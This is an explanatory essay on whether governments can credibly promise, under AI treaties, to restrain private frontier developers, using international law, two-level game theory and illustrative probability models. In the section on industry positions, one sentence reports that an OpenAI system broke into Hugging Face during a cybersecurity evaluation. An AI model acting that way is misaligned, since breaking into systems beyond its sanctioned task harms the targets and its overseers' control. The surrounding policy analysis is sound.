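# Whether states can credibly commit to AI treaties on behalf of their private developers

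## What a government promises when private companies build the AI

International agreements on artificial intelligence bind the states that join them, but private companies build most of the strongest AI systems. A government that signs such an agreement must use its own laws, agencies and courts to get companies to do what it has promised. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others have reason to expect the government to keep it even if doing so later harms its interests. Whether a state can make such a commitment on behalf of companies it neither owns nor runs depends partly on what it promises.

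Suppose two states, A and B, agree to cap AI training runs at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). In a training run, a developer's chips process data and adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, its weights, until the model performs well. FLOP are the arithmetic steps the chips carry out in the process. Two years later, a company in A finishes a run three times the size of the cap. No official ordered the run or knew about it. A's foreign ministry maintains that A has kept its word, since the government itself trained nothing. B's foreign ministry answers that the treaty was meant to prevent such models, and one now exists.

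### Who builds frontier AI and whom a treaty binds

The companies are frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, observes that corporations, more than states, now control access to the most advanced computing power and models and set the direction of research. It puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion. Companies also hold most of the data on what the models can do and how they fail, so a government may know less about the activity it has promised to limit than the companies do.

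Nuclear arms control mostly avoided this problem. When Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy missiles, each government owned its missiles and commanded the officers who kept them.

A treaty creates duties for the states that consent to it. With few exceptions, companies have no direct duties under it, so a cap on training reaches them indirectly, through their government. The government signs and ratifies the treaty. In most systems, the legislature then passes implementing legislation, which is domestic law that turns the state's duty into duties on companies and people. An agency writes detailed rules, collects reports and inspects data centres, while courts hear companies' objections and decide on penalties. These steps are meant to lead someone at the company to decide not to start a training run that would exceed the cap. A government can fail at any of these steps even when it intends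 to comply, which political scientists call involuntary defection.

### What international law asks of the state

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If its legislature votes down the necessary statute, or its highest court strikes it down, the state still owes the other parties what it promised. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. This exception does not help a government that consented properly and then could not deliver. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. However, the State Department treats much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty.

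A's better argument is that the company is not the state. The rules here come from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, though international courts rely on them heavily. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own violates one of its obligations, and attribution is the name for the rules that decide whose conduct counts. Under Article 4, legislatures, ministries, courts and regional governments always do. A private company does so only in special circumstances:

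- under Article 5, when the law has given it governmental powers and it is using them;
- under Article 8, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control;
- under Article 11, when the state afterwards adopts the conduct as its own.

Courts have read these exceptions strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American money, training and equipment for the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States, because it lacked effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a research grant, a defence contract or cheap electricity would not make a developer's training run an act of the state.

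So A is probably right that the run was not its own act, but it may have a separate duty to stop others. In the case of the American hostages in Tehran, the same Court found in 1980 that the militants who stormed the embassy had not at first acted for Iran. Iran was still responsible because its authorities had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. The general form of this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms by private parties under its jurisdiction. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court explained that a state must not only adopt rules but also enforce them with some vigilance and monitor what public and private operators do.

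In July 2025, the Court applied the idea to private industry on a much larger scale in its advisory opinion on climate change. It held that a state can be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, so an injured state does not have to show that the emitting company acted for the government. The Court also described the standard of diligence as stringent and tied it to each state's capabilities. By analogy, a rich state with expert agencies would find it harder than a poor one to claim that it did not know what its AI companies were doing.

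The opinion is not binding, and the judges were interpreting climate treaties and the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. No international court has yet found a comparable customary duty that covers the training of AI models, so A and B have to rely almost entirely on the duty they write down themselves.

### Promising a result and promising an effort

Some duties require a state to bring about an outcome. Others require it only to use the means reasonably available to prevent a harm, and a state that does so has complied even if the harm occurs. Whether a training run breaches a treaty can therefore depend on which kind of duty the wording creates.

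| What A promised | When A is in breach | What B has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No run above the cap will take place in A | As soon as the company exceeds the cap | Whether the run happened |
| A will take all appropriate measures to prevent runs above the cap | Only if A's rules, monitoring or enforcement fell short | How well A's regulators do their work |
| A will make runs above the cap a criminal offence | If A fails to enact the law | What is on A's statute book |

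A promise of results looks best for B, the treaty partner that must decide whether to believe A. It gives B a clear test, provided B can detect the run. But it also makes A answerable for conduct it cannot fully control, so a careful government may refuse to sign or hold out for a higher cap. A promise of effort is easier to sign but also easier to dispute, since A can admit that the run happened but deny that it breached the treaty. A duty to legislate is the easiest to check, but a statute that nobody enforces would satisfy it. Drafters can combine these forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits states from making chemical weapons and requires them to impose the same prohibitions, with criminal penalties, on people and companies in their territory.

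Deep-sea mining offers a close precedent for treaty duties over private companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor has to ensure that the company follows the rules. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal interpreted "ensure" as a duty of effort, so a sponsor that has adopted suitable laws and enforces them is not liable for every violation by the company. The judges added that a contract with the company is not enough by itself, and that the state needs measures within its legal system. If a court took the same view of an AI treaty, a government that relied only on voluntary agreements with its frontier developers would have a weak defence.

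### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has adopted a binding Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 3 treats the public and private sectors differently. Parties must apply the convention to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of the Convention". A party can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

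The split came out of the negotiations. A committee of the Council of Europe drafted the text between June 2022 and March 2024, and ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to the European Commission (2025). The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, took part in the talks. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States was pressing for a text that would cover companies only where a state opted in. The final wording is a compromise that requires every party to do something about private actors but lets each decide what. The Council of Europe's explanatory report presents the aim as compliance by both public and private actors. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, the organization's own Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does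 not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also traces the treaty's coverage of companies to the setting in which states negotiated it.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three,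 because the EU is not a member state.

Only three signatories had filed declarations about private actors, and a treaty partner could learn more from some than from others. Norway commits in a single sentence to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The European Union makes the same commitment and says it will carry it out through its AI Act for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" but does not name any. A partner can look up the AI Act and follow its enforcement, whereas Ukraine's declaration for now mostly repeats the duty it is supposed to explain.

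None of this would settle the dispute between A and B. Article 3 also leaves out national defence, and it exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run inside a company's data centre would usually fall under the research exemption.

### What draft AI safety treaties would require

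Researchers and campaigners have written proposals aimed at training itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews those published since 2023 and finds that most start from a threshold of training compute, the computing power used to train a model. The thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the highest is about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A government that accepted such a limit today would be promising to reverse what its companies already do, which is harder to deliver than a ban on some future step.

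The proposals also differ in what they would let companies do. Under Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Each government would in effect promise to keep private developers from exceeding the lower limit. Scholefield and her co-authors would let companies continue above a threshold, subject to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A government would then be promising that its companies will accept these audits and pause development when the network requires it.

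Bilge's version demands more political strength at the outset, because a government must take a business away from some of its most valuable companies. Once the law is in force, though, officials have a fairly simple question to answer: did anyone exceed the number? The audit treaty is easier on the companies and asks much more of the regulators, who must judge year after year whether a particular model is safe enough. The science for that judgement is immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has acknowledged that present-day evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A government could therefore honestly promise that its developers will undergo the tests, but not that every model that passes them will be harmless. (Other proposals would certify whole states instead of single companies.)

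### Where US–China diplomacy stands

No agreement between the United States and China yet contains a limit of this kind. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of a new round of talks, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

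The new round began in September 2026, within the two countries' trade negotiations. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, and the White House both announced these steps, but neither announced a cap, a licensing duty or any other rule for developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Even this modest arrangement depends on private companies, because if a developer loses control of a model and doesn't disclose it, its government may not know there is anything to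 report.

The talk became somewhat more specific in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported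 that more than a week later neither government had explained how this would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase appears in neither the Xinhua nor the AsiaOne account.

The Lima and Shenzhen understandings both concern weapons and armed forces, where a president can simply give orders. They put no duty on a frontier developer, so they don't test the kind of promise that A made to B. Neither government seems eager to test it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can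 regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification (the checking of each other's compliance) if it gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. By early December, no public report had confirmed that the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

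## How domestic politics limits what a government can promise

If the United States and China ever negotiate a cap on training runs, each government will also have to bargain at home with legislators, agencies, companies and voters who can block the agreement or make it unworkable. Putnam (1988) called this double negotiation a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, and political scientists who study it still usually start from his model.

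### Putnam's two-level game

At Level I, negotiators for the two governments bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each government's constituents decide separately whether to accept it. In practice the levels overlap, because negotiators consult at home before they travel and drop proposals they expect to fail there. Both sides must accept the same text, so if one legislature rewrites a clause, the negotiators have to reopen the talks. In effect, constituents can only accept or reject the agreement as written.

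Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any decision at home, formal or informal, that a state needs in order to endorse an agreement or carry it out. If a government in debt negotiates an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed in this sense. Frontier developers could be in a similar position to the unions. They have no vote in the US Senate, but a government would need their records and staff to make audits work, and they can go to court or move projects abroad.

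A state's win-set is the set of international agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no decision. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

The size of a win-set depends partly on what people expect to happen without an agreement. People comfortable with the status quo have little reason to make concessions, which is why Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements. People with a lot at stake also participate more in the decision. A training cap would impose heavy costs on a few companies and spread its benefits across everyone else, so the companies would probably participate much more than most of the beneficiaries.

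Ratification rules and party discipline also affect what a government can promise. Because the US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a treaty, 34 of the 100 senators can block one that most of their colleagues support. A government whose party votes reliably with it can promise more. Negotiators can also enlarge their win-sets with favours, as Jimmy Carter's White House did when it offered public works projects to senators wavering over the Panama Canal treaty. For AI, the equivalent might be faster grid connections for developers that accept a cap. Such a favour helps only if it wins over someone whose support the government still lacks.

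Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could comply but expects to gain more by cheating, from involuntary defection, which results from failed ratification. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. A reputation for honesty gives limited protection against involuntary defection, since a president may sincerely want to keep a promise and still lose the vote. Outsiders may also struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a government that has chosen to cheat has an incentive to blame its legislature or its companies.

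Small win-sets make a breakdown more likely, but they also strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position, as the economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out nearly thirty years earlier. During the canal talks, the US secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. It is hard to push a negotiator who can truthfully say this into further concessions, whereas a dictator making the same claim would be hard to believe. The Senate rule that helps American diplomats get better terms therefore also makes other states warier of relying on the treaties those diplomats sign.

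### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's main example is an economic summit at which the participants kept almost all their promises. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product. Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980.

In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. German chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let other leaders push him into a stimulus that he privately favoured. American officials sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. The summit also made possible a trade that could not be arranged within domestic politics. Some opponents of higher oil prices would accept them in return for export jobs, which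 only faster growth abroad could supply.

Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have taken the benefits and done nothing. But in April 1979 he ordered a gradual end to oil price controls, which would raise American prices to world levels by October 1981. Putnam concludes that breaking the promise would have harmed Carter too much at home and abroad. The other leaders had been more worried that he would be unable to keep it than that he would choose not to.

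By analogy with the Bonn summit, an AI treaty could strengthen officials who already want limits on developers. But Bonn is a favourable case. Carter could lift the controls by administrative decision after opponents in Congress had blocked the policy, while a training cap would probably need a statute. The summit was also among allies, and Putnam expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when the public sees its source as an adversary, as many Americans see China.

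### A training cap on a line

In the earlier example of states A and B, the possible training caps lie on a line from strict to loose. A has the leading developers and wants a loose cap. B is behind, wants a strict cap, and will not join a treaty whose cap is looser than 10²⁸ FLOP. The invented figures below show what happens as more players in A gain a veto.

| Who must accept the cap in A | Strictest cap A can ratify | Caps both states can ratify |
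|---|---|---|
| The government and legislature | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| Developers too, if they want room for their current training runs | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| Developers too, if they also want room for much larger future runs | 10²⁹ FLOP | None |

Without a company veto, both states could ratify any cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. If the negotiators settle on the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, they agree on 10²⁷. If developers gain a veto to protect their current runs, the range narrows to between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸, and the midpoint rises to about 3 × 10²⁷. A's negotiator therefore gets a cap about three times as loose by having less freedom at home. If the developers also insist on room for future runs, there is no cap that both states could ratify, and the treaty fails.

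### What Iida and Milner changed

In this example, everyone knows where the limits are. Putnam noted that negotiators who knew the limits would never submit an agreement that was bound to fail. Keisuke Iida, who formalized parts of Putnam's metaphor using game theory in the 1990s, attributed failed ratification to incomplete information about what domestic players want.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose neither negotiator knows whether the strictest cap A can ratify is 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, but both think there is a 70 per cent chance that it is 10²⁶. B makes a single offer, and A's negotiator would sign either treaty rather than have none. A ratified cap of 10²⁶ is worth 10 points to B, a cap of 10²⁷ is worth 6, and no treaty is worth nothing. The stricter offer has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, while the looser one is certain to be ratified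 but is worth only 6. B therefore asks for 10²⁶, and three times in ten A's domestic players reject a treaty that its negotiator signed in good faith, even though they would have accepted the looser cap.

Iida found that polling domestic players, such as companies and legislators, before the talks can make the problem worse, because it gives them a reason to misstate what they would accept. A developer that could accept 10²⁷ might insist on 10²⁸ in the hope of a better deal, and the prospect of renegotiation creates the same temptation. Iida also found that bargains tend to be relatively even when both sides face constraints at home, so the advantage Putnam saw in a small win-set depends partly on the other side not having one.

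Helen Milner, in work partly written with Peter Rosendorff, replaced Putnam's broad group of constituents with an executive that negotiates, a legislature that must approve the result and interest groups that influence both. In her models, cooperation becomes less likely as the preferences of the executive and the legislature move apart. A reluctant legislature improves the executive's bargaining position up to a point, beyond which it prevents agreement. Milner's results suggest that a division between the president and the body whose consent the president needs will usually hurt a deal, whereas Putnam had stressed that divisions at home can sometimes help one.

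Her other change is to treat interest groups as a source of information as well as money and votes. Legislators often know less than the executive about what an agreement will do, so they look to groups that understand it and whose biases they know. Few senators could judge for themselves whether a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would cripple an American company or barely affect it. If every developer condemned the treaty, most senators would probably assume the cap would be crippling. An endorsement from even one developer could reassure some senators, provided they didn't suspect the developer of trying to hurt its competitors.

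### Where the AI companies stand

Frontier developers differ on whether to slow down, and some calls for it have come from inside the companies. In July 2026, staff at several rival developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it urged Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The statement came after an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

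Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, publicly agreed within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei also wanted democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's policy chief asked for a national law requiring frontier models to be tested and letting the government block unsafe ones.

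Other influential people in the industry oppose that kind of law. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that regulation's effect depends on its content and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies, including itself (Fortune, August 2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar charge about Amodei's earlier proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests.

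Both camps fear losing to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that a two-year American lead might let companies spend six months making their systems safe, whereas evenly matched rivals would have no good options. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urges policymakers to lock in the American lead by tightening controls on the computing power available to Chinese developers. Yet both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were open to slowing down if Chinese companies agreed to do the same, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

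These positions are consistent if each company would most like its rivals to slow down without it, would rather everyone slow down than everyone race, and would least like to slow down alone. A company with those preferences would oppose an American rule that didn't bind Chinese developers, but might accept a treaty that bound them too. Its opposition to a domestic law therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would react to an international one.

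### Lobbying and campaign money

The clearest recent case of industry influence over a federal AI measure is a plan for the government to test powerful models before release. Trump intended to sign an order on 21 May 2026 that set a 90-day review window, but he dropped it after speaking with Sacks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which cited Politico. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that AI companies had also warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. The order Trump signed in June set a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

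The companies did not get everything they wanted, and others objected too. IAPP describes a divided administration in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models. *New AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, attributes the shorter window to concerns in both the White House and the industry. Still, the window shrank by two-thirds within weeks and without a vote in Congress. An American diplomat who had promised a treaty partner 90-day reviews in early May could not have kept that promise by June.

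Campaign money has produced less visible results. In the 2026 cycle, super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI-related money into races for 68 congressional seats. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First in February (WYSU, 2026), but barred the use of its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

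The table shows what the two sides spent in five notable races, using Sataua's figures.

| Race | Industry-backed spending | Pro-safety spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
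| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. His defeat was therefore a less clear warning to other legislators than it looked. In South Carolina, the AI super PACs' money became a liability for Graham when her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Sledge calculated that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested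 general-election races. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results make it harder to believe that developers can secure a veto in Congress by spending on campaigns, although 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the effect of AI money is hard to isolate. Private access to the White House seems to have achieved more, for much less money. The results also don't show that the new Congress would approve a treaty. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the backlash to data centres, and a voter who objects to one nearby may have no view on a training cap negotiated with China.

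### When companies might want a treaty

The worked example assumed that giving companies a say can only shrink A's win-set. That is true of a formal veto, because requiring another player's consent can never allow more agreements to pass. But companies also lobby, testify and advise, and can thereby persuade other players to accept a treaty those players would otherwise reject.

Developers may have good commercial reasons to support a treaty. A developer that wants to slow down fears that its competitors will keep going, and a private agreement with them carries legal risks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an American antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Chatbot subscribers have since sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. A treaty backed by domestic law could impose the same limit on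 all the developers and on their Chinese rivals.

The chemical industry offers a precedent for companies supporting international limits on their own products. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of such limits. American producers feared that without them, the United States would regulate its own companies while foreign competitors kept selling CFCs. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. However, DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI developer under a training cap has no obvious substitute for its next model.

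Developers can also endorse a slowdown at little risk until a government proposes a specific limit. Altman has endorsed pacing, while Brockman, his company's president, has helped fund the network that wants light regulation. Anthropic welcomed the 30-day order, although Amodei argued days later that it should go further and make testing mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. China may also reject the limits a company supports. A cap combined with tight chip controls would preserve the American lead, which makes it attractive to American developers but unattractive to Beijing. Their support would enlarge the American win-set without adding agreements that China would also accept.

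Disagreement among companies could still give a negotiator more options. Putnam illustrates the point with a group that must choose between two agreements. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators want a treaty based on audits and would reject a training cap, while another 45 want a cap and would reject audits. The remaining ten prefer a cap but would accept either. Each treaty would then get 55 votes, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other side will sign. If instead 90 legislators wanted audits or nothing, only the audit treaty could pass.

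The US Senate's two-thirds rule reverses this result. Neither treaty would reach 67 votes in the divided legislature, while the audit treaty would pass easily in the more united one. For a formal American treaty, a split between Anthropic and its critics helps only if one side can win over many of the other's supporters. An agreement that Congress could approve by simple majorities would leave more room for the kind of bargain Putnam describes.

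The president can also stop a treaty that the Senate and foreign governments would accept. Putnam estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate and the American public would have approved the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with reservations that Britain and France could accept, but Woodrow Wilson rejected them. Trump spoke against global AI regulation in November 2026, two months after the heads of three frontier developers had endorsed a slower pace. The president may now be harder to persuade to accept a binding limit than some of the companies it would cover.

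## How a treaty partner decides whether to believe the promise

Suppose A's president signs a cap on training runs. B must then decide whether to limit its own developers in return. Those limits would set B back from the first day, but B might not learn for years whether A's companies were keeping to the cap.

### Making a promise costly to break

Schelling, who used game theory to study threats and promises, saw that a promise is weak if the person making it will later do better by breaking it. Others have reason to believe the promise when that person would be worse off breaking it, or can't break it. A government can therefore gain something from other states by giving up part of its freedom.

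Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to back up their words. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they face only if they go back on their word, such as anger among voters. Or they can sink costs by giving something up at the start, whatever happens later. Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do when the time comes. A purely sunk cost doesn't change that later choice, but it is evidence that the leader cares about the outcome, because one who cared little would be unlikely to accept it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction to international institutions, which can either commit a state or help it signal its intentions.

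Under a training cap, A would tie its hands by agreeing to pay B a large sum whenever a run in A exceeded the cap. It would sink costs by hiring 500 inspectors before the treaty took effect. Both steps would give B some evidence of how much A's leaders want to comply. But A's leaders may want to comply and still fail, whereas the leaders Fearon describes can keep their word if they choose to. B therefore needs evidence of A's ability as well as its will. The inspectors are better evidence of ability than the pledge of money, since they would help A find runs above the cap.

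AI adds its own difficulties, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines for a different promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that deters a state today may look trivial after AI has made that state far richer or stronger. Officials' intentions can change as they get closer to having that power, and new officials may want different things. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. They also find sunk costs unconvincing here, because a state that planned to cheat would incur them too to gain time.

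A state could make its promise more believable by handing over assets in advance that it would recover only by keeping its word, although such arrangements have little precedent. Making a breach impossible, for instance through limits built into AI systems or chips, would be more convincing still, provided the treaty partner could confirm that the state had no other systems hidden.

### Four stages at which the promise can fail

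B can judge the promise more precisely by separately estimating the chance that it survives each stage between A's signature and the conduct of A's companies. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the promise has survived the earlier stages.

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance that the whole promise holds if this stage were certain |
|---|---|---|
| A's legislature passes the law | 0.80 | 0.59 |
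| The law survives in court | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Companies comply | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| The policy survives five years of politics, at 0.95 a year | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The chance that the promise holds throughout is the product of the four probabilities, 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.47. The promise is therefore slightly more likely to fail than to hold, even though every stage looks fairly safe.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 points to B, being cheated is worth −6, and having no deal is worth 0. If the promise holds with probability p, joining is worth 4p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6. At p = 0.47, B expects to lose about 1.3 points by joining, so it stays out even though nobody in A's government plans to cheat.

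Perfect obedience by A's companies would not change B's mind, because it would raise the overall chance only to 0.53. Making political survival certain is the only single improvement that would raise the chance above 0.6, and only slightly. That ranking depends on the invented figures, because certainty helps most at the stage most likely to fail. B could also wait until the law has passed and survived in court. The remaining chance would then be 0.9 × 0.77, or about 0.7, and joining would be worthwhile. But A may refuse to restrain its companies alone in the meantime.

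B can reasonably sign a treaty that it thinks will probably fail, as long as it will usually discover a breach in time. Suppose B discovers 80 per cent of breaches soon enough to resume its own development before it falls far behind, and loses 1 point from each of these instead of 6. The expected loss from a breach is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 points, and the threshold falls to 2/(4 + 2), or one third. With a 0.47 chance that the promise holds, B now expects to gain about 0.8 points.

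An 80 per cent detection rate is hard to achieve, however. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that developers have reported their activities accurately, that the reported activities follow the rules, that known data centres have no unreported uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator who wants to avoid detection will cheat where the check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of breaches of the first three kinds but only 40 per cent of those in hidden data centres, B should plan on a rate of about 40 per cent. The expected loss is then 4 points and the threshold is 0.5, which is just high enough to keep B out.

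### What the model leaves out

The stages affect one another. A law passed with votes from both parties is probably more likely to survive the next election, and companies that helped write it have less reason to sue. Improving one stage can also damage another. If a stricter law made company compliance certain but lowered the chance of surviving in court from 0.85 to 0.75, the overall chance would still fall slightly, to 0.46.

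The model is too pessimistic because it treats every failure as total. A single company that slightly exceeds the cap does B much less harm than A's complete withdrawal would. If the treaty collapses in its fifth year, B has already had four years of restraint from A. But the calculation covers only one side's promise. A must judge B's promise too, and if each promise has a 0.47 chance of holding and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both hold is 0.22.

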